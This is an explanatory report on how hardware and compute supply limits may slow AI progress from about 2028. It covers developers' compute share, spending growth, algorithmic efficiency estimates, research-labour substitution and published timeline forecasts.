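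Checking where a chip is doesn't reveal who uses it over the internet. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* therefore calls for rules requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, as banks must. Without such rules, the US government could know the location of every exported chip and still not know how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad.

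## Will limited hardware slow AI progress?

Limited hardware will probably start to slow AI progress around 2028 or 2029 but is unlikely to stop it. The leading developers' computing power is growing faster than the world's total because they take a larger share of that total each year, which they cannot do indefinitely. How much progress slows after that depends largely on whether better AI methods also need more hardware, and researchers disagree about this.

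### How long can leading developers outgrow supply?

Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, set out the argument in May 2026. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in 2024 and again in 2025. Its chips also improved, so its computing power grew about 4× a year. The world's stock of AI computing power grew about 3× in 2025. A developer that grows faster than the world gains share:

share after *t* years = share today × (developer's growth / world growth)^*t*

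Josh You starts with OpenAI and Anthropic at a combined 20% and assumes both keep growing 4× a year. The middle column below shows his case, and the last column uses the 2.5× growth in new capacity since 2024.

| Years from start | Share if supply grows 3× a year | Share if supply grows 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 40% |
| 2.5 | 41% | 65% |
| 3 | 47% | 82% |
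| 5 | 84% | over 100% |

A small change in world growth greatly changes how soon the two companies reach about 80%. They take five years if world growth is 3×, but three if it is 2.5×. Starting from the 28% they might have at the end of 2026, they would reach 80% in early 2029 with world growth of 2.5×.

OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have to slow down before that, because long contracts and Google's and Meta's own needs tie up many of the remaining chips. If the two companies could never get more than 60% of the running supply, they would hit that limit in the summer of 2028. Competition shortens the time further. The five best-equipped developers already had about 38% of the running supply at the end of 2025, so if all five grew 4× a year, they would reach 80% in 2027.

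The 4× yearly growth in OpenAI's computing power is the weakest number in the argument, because it is based on only two years. OpenAI expects its growth to slow a little. It forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity would grow 2.5× a year instead of 3×. If chips keep improving at the same rate, its computing power would grow about 3.3× a year, and its share would take two and a half years to double instead of one and a half.

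### What 4× growth would cost

Once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, they can grow only as fast as the chip industry. To keep them growing at 4×, the whole industry would have to grow at 4×:

growth in computing power = growth in spending × growth in computing power per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. For computing power to grow 4× a year, spending would therefore have to grow about 3.1× a year (4 / 1.3). Computing power per dollar improved faster in 2025, by 1.6×, as spending by the largest cloud companies rose 70% and new computing power grew 2.7×. Even if that continued, spending would have to grow 2.5× a year.

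Josh You considers it plausible that AI capital spending will reach $1 trillion in 2027, almost 1% of world output. If spending then grew by 2.5× to 3.1× a year, it would reach $6 trillion to $10 trillion in 2029. He thinks only a dramatic AI-driven economic boom could support that. Chip factories would have to expand as fast as spending.

Computing power can still grow a lot when spending growth slows. Suppose sales reach 36 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and the cumulative total sold reaches 57 million, as in the earlier illustration. If spending then stayed flat and chips improved by 30% a year, the total would grow 1.8× in 2027, 1.6× in 2028 and 1.5× in 2029. The computing power of a developer with a constant share of the total would grow at the same rates. This is why Josh You expects a slowdown but sees no reason to expect a "wall".

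### From computing power to capability

A language model gets better at predicting text as its developer uses more computing power to train it. The error falls in a regular pattern that researchers call a scaling law, but each further improvement takes much more computing power than the last. The philosopher Toby Ord told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much computing power. That increase would take ten years if a developer's computing power grew 4× a year, and 15 years if it grew 2.5× a year.

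A slightly lower prediction error can let a model complete a task it would otherwise fail, so prediction error doesn't show what a model can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures capability more directly by combining results from many tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes its statistical method, which puts models on one scale even if they were given different tests.

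Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use Epoch AI's data to estimate how the index rises with training compute:

gain in ECI points = 6.5 × ln(growth in training compute)

Each doubling of computing power therefore adds about 4.5 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. By this formula, a developer would need about 12 times as much computing power to get the same gain from hardware alone.

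Developers also improve their methods. Cunningham and colleagues treat a method that halves the computing power needed for a given result as equivalent to doubling the hardware. Effective compute is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. The next table applies the formula to three growth rates, assuming that training compute grows as fast as a developer's total compute. It starts from methods that improve 3× a year, a common estimate.

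| Growth in computing power per year | ECI points from hardware | Total if methods keep improving 3× | Total if methods slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 9 | 16 | 16 |
| 2.5× | 6 | 13 | 11 |
| 1.5× | 3 | 10 | 5 |

If growth in computing power fell from 4× to 2.5×, capability would rise about a fifth more slowly, assuming methods kept improving at the same pace. If improvements in methods depended on hardware, capability would rise about a third more slowly. The difference between the two cases would be much larger if spending stayed flat.

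These numbers are rough because it is hard to separate the effects of hardware from those of methods. Newer models usually have more hardware and better methods, so researchers comparing models can credit hardware with gains that came from methods. They can also underestimate how much methods improved if the companies with the most hardware also have the best methods.

### How long a task can AI complete?

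The research organisation METR measures an AI model's capability by its time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in computing power would affect the time horizon.

Slower hardware growth would slow AI capability in two ways if the time horizon depends on effective compute and better methods come from experiments, which also need hardware. Training runs would be smaller, and there would be fewer experiments. If ideas also get harder to find, methods can keep improving at a steady rate only if the computing power for experiments keeps growing. Under these assumptions, halving the growth rate of computing power (from 4× a year to 2×, for example) also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

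*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the horizon in METR's updated series has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Under this rule, if growth in computing power fell from 4× to 2.5×, the doubling time would lengthen to about 198 days. That is almost exactly the average pace from 2019 to 2025, so AI would still improve quickly even after a substantial slowdown.

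Whitfill and colleagues tested part of their model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family differ in size but use nearly the same methods. Models trained with ten times as much compute had time horizons about 2.8 times as long, and the relationship was similar in both families. But it weakened slightly for the largest models, and two families are a small sample.

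OpenAI's spending projections imply slower growth in computing power from about 2028. In a forecast based on these projections, AI can complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend had continued. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that only hardware improves methods. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers, halving the growth of computing power cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But they left out the possibility that AI systems could do enough of the research to replace the missing hardware. METR's earlier paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicted a milder effect, in which limits on computing power would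 slow the trend "somewhat" and more investment in better methods would partly offset the slowdown.

### Better methods

Estimates of how quickly methods improve vary widely, from 1.5× to 60× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) points out that three well-known sources agree on about 3× to 4×. One is Epoch AI's finding that the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months. The others are a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a calculation from the falling prices of open models.

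The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which tracks the least training compute anyone has used to reach a given level of capability. The lowest comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested individual methods in experiments.

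| Source | Improvement per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 1.5× for small models, 2.5× for the largest | learning to predict text |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | about 3× | learning to predict text |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | all of training |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | about 4× | his guess |
| Anson Ho of Epoch AI, 2026 | 10× | all of training |
| MIRI | 16× to 60× | reaching a level that others have reached |

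Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. A company that copies an existing level of capability can use published methods and learn from the outputs of stronger models. The leading developers can't do this for capabilities that no model has yet, so the MIRI figure is weak evidence of how fast they could advance with limited hardware. But even estimates of the same thing are very uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues give a 95% range of 1.9× to 37× around their estimate of 3.5×.

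Gundlach and colleagues raise a more serious problem. An earlier study estimated that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5× a year. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations on small models and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature added less than another tenfold. Together, these gains come to less than 100-fold, or about 1.5× a year.

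Much of the missing gain depends on the amount of computing power used. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, beats the older LSTM design by a larger margin as computing power grows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that the growing advantage of one old invention can look like a steady stream of new ones, even when developers have only added hardware. If hardware growth slowed, that part of the apparent progress in methods would slow too.

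Cunningham and colleagues argue that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more hardware each year. With a fixed supply, developers would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university researchers already do. This argument is reasonable but only a partial answer, and no leading developer has had to work this way yet.

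*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* calculates that if methods keep improving 3× a year on their own and hardware improves 1.4× a year, effective compute would still grow tenfold every 1.6 years, even if AI investment stopped rising as a share of the economy. If computing power instead grew 4× a year, the same increase would take about 11 months. If methods improved only 1.5× a year and hardware 1.4×, it would take just over three years.

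### Getting more from the same chips

Developers can also free some hardware by serving users more efficiently. For example, a developer might use 40% of its computing power to serve users, roughly Anthropic's share in 2025. If its capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6× in a year, like the world's, but the amount of service it provided grew only 2.6×, like 8-bit compute, it could serve users with about 23% of its computing power. The share left for research would rise from 60% to about 77%, an increase of almost 30%.

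That gain equals about three months of growth at 2.5× a year, and it comes only once. It also disappears if customers use the extra capacity, which seems likely after token use grew about tenfold in a year.

Developers have more room to move computing power within their research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for the final training of models it released, and the other 90% for experiments, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Suppose a developer's research compute grows 2.5× a year but it wants its largest training run to grow 4×. The run's share would then have to rise:

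| Year | Final training | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 26% | 74% |
| 3 | 41% | 59% |

In the third year, the computing power for experiments would still double. A developer could therefore keep its training runs growing at the old rate for several years after growth in its total computing power had slowed. But it would run fewer experiments than it otherwise would have, and each test of a new method at close to full size would use more of its computing budget.

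AI systems that help with research need computing power too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Unless that share was tiny at first, it must already leave noticeably less for training and experiments. Dean's forecast for AI 2027 includes a similar shift. He expected that by late 2027, the leading company would use only about a fifth of its computing power for training runs and another fifth for serving customers. Experiments for its AI researchers would use 35%, but running those researchers would use just 5 to 10%.

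### Can AI research speed up on fixed hardware?

AI research needs people or AI systems to think of ideas, and computing power to test them. If AI systems could do the thinking, a company would have far more research labour than it has today. Whether the extra labour could make up for scarce computing power depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution between the two, or σ. It can if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, scarce computing power eventually stops progress from speeding up, however much labour there is.

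This table shows how much total research effort would grow if labour increased and computing power stayed the same, assuming both start out equally important.

| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× |
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 330× |

People who think researchers' work can largely substitute for computing power argue that more researchers could design better experiments, choose them more carefully and test more ideas on small models. Sceptics reply that somebody eventually has to test an idea at large scale, and that more thinking cannot replace that test.

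*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the past behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. As computing power became cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the companies bought much more of it per employee. If this means they readily replaced labour as prices changed, σ must be high. This method gave 2.58, shown in the last row of the table.

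But the largest models were growing as well. A researcher who needs to test ideas on a model close to the leading ones needs more computing power each year to run the same number of tests. When Whitfill and Wu counted large experiments instead of raw computing power, they found that the cost of an experiment had risen faster than the cost of a researcher, and they estimated σ at about zero. The same history can therefore support either side, depending on how large an experiment has to be to be useful.

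The data can't settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations from four companies and had to estimate many of the wages. They assumed that research compute was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's experiments in the same year used nine times as much compute as final training. Using the wrong ratio does little harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but it could badly distort the second result if the true ratio changed over time.

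Cunningham and colleagues ask a more practical question: how much more productive must a better AI model make research for progress to speed up by itself? They multiply three numbers, and progress accelerates on fixed hardware if the product is above 1:

return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × 6.5

The last number links effective compute to the index. The return to research is set at 1 because methods and research inputs have both grown about 3× a year. Each extra ECI point would then have to raise research effort by at least 15%.

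Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is a compounded gain of about 9% for each of the 16 points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated the effect. On these figures, AI research isn't accelerating by itself yet.

The threshold depends on how fast methods improve, which is disputed. If they improve 10× a year, as Anson Ho estimates, and research inputs still grow 3×, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. Anthropic's reported gain would then be large enough to meet it. The gain per point is also probably rising, since early models hardly helped with research. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last nine points, the gain per point would already match the original 15% threshold.

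Other evidence is mixed. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, completed very demanding code on about 8% of working days, up from about 2% a year earlier.

METR let AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but made little further progress after the first few thousand dollars per run. Human researchers needed about $2,500 for each 1% gain, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run, but it fits a common worry that AI will find the easy improvements and then get stuck. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's speed can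 at most double its output.

Tadepalli studies a different limit. He distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of computing power. Progress on fixed hardware keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough. If AI takes on more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work. Greater efficiency alone isn't enough either, because people still have to do the tasks AI can't, and the rest of the research has to wait for them.

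Tadepalli divides the growth of each factor by the growth of research staff, with an adjustment for how much tasks depend on one another. For runaway progress, both results have to be above 1. His central estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks and only 1.07 for efficiency. He repeats the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible inputs, and both results are above 1 in 49% of cases. He warns against reading this as a 49% chance of runaway progress, because he chose the inputs to cover the published estimates.

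Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of his cases. Progress accelerated in none of the cases in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. But his calculation counts only the chips that run AI researchers. It leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which Whitfill and Wu's low estimate suggests are limits too. Including them should lower the 49%, though nobody has calculated by how much.

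### What forecasters assume about hardware

Forecasters often disagree about AI progress partly because they expect different amounts of hardware. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) predicts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its dates slightly earlier again. The group's original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute such an AI needs, so the date depends directly on hardware growth.

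Toby Ord, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thinks a wave of new computing power will still help in the short term, but his main concern is how much developers gain from it. Letting models work longer on each answer becomes very expensive, and the newer training methods work best where a computer can check the answer.

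*Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic about hardware itself. It forecasts that training compute will grow only a third to a quarter as fast after 2027 to 2029, unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Training compute has recently grown 5× a year, so this would mean growth of 1.5× to 1.7× a year. Progress that took six years after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25 years. The paper also forecasts that developers will run out of natural text at about the same time.

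| Forecast | Assumption about hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dean, for AI 2027 | the leading company grows 3.4× a year through 2027 | superintelligent AI by the end of 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | growth slows in later years | Kokotajlo's median for automated programming is mid-2028 |
| Toby Ord | a wave of new computing power, then poorer returns | slower progress from 2027 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | OpenAI's projections, with slower growth from about 2028 | one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029 |
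| *Slowdown After 2028* | training compute grows 1.5× to 1.7× a year after 2027–2029 | important capabilities could take decades |

Dean's 3.4× growth figure relied on the leading company's share growing 1.5× a year, from about 5% to 20%. His scenario therefore left much less room for that share to grow after 2027, but he didn't have to explain what would happen to hardware growth after that point.

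Timing explains much of the gap between these forecasts. If AI can take over most programming by mid-2028, the leading developers will still be able to increase their share at that point, and hardware limits will have had little time to delay the milestone. AI-assisted research might then make up for some of the later slowdown. If the milestone is still years away in 2029, developers will have to reach it while computing power grows more slowly. The AI Futures Project cites the slower growth of both hardware and research staff in that later period as one reason why its own forecast has a long tail of late dates.
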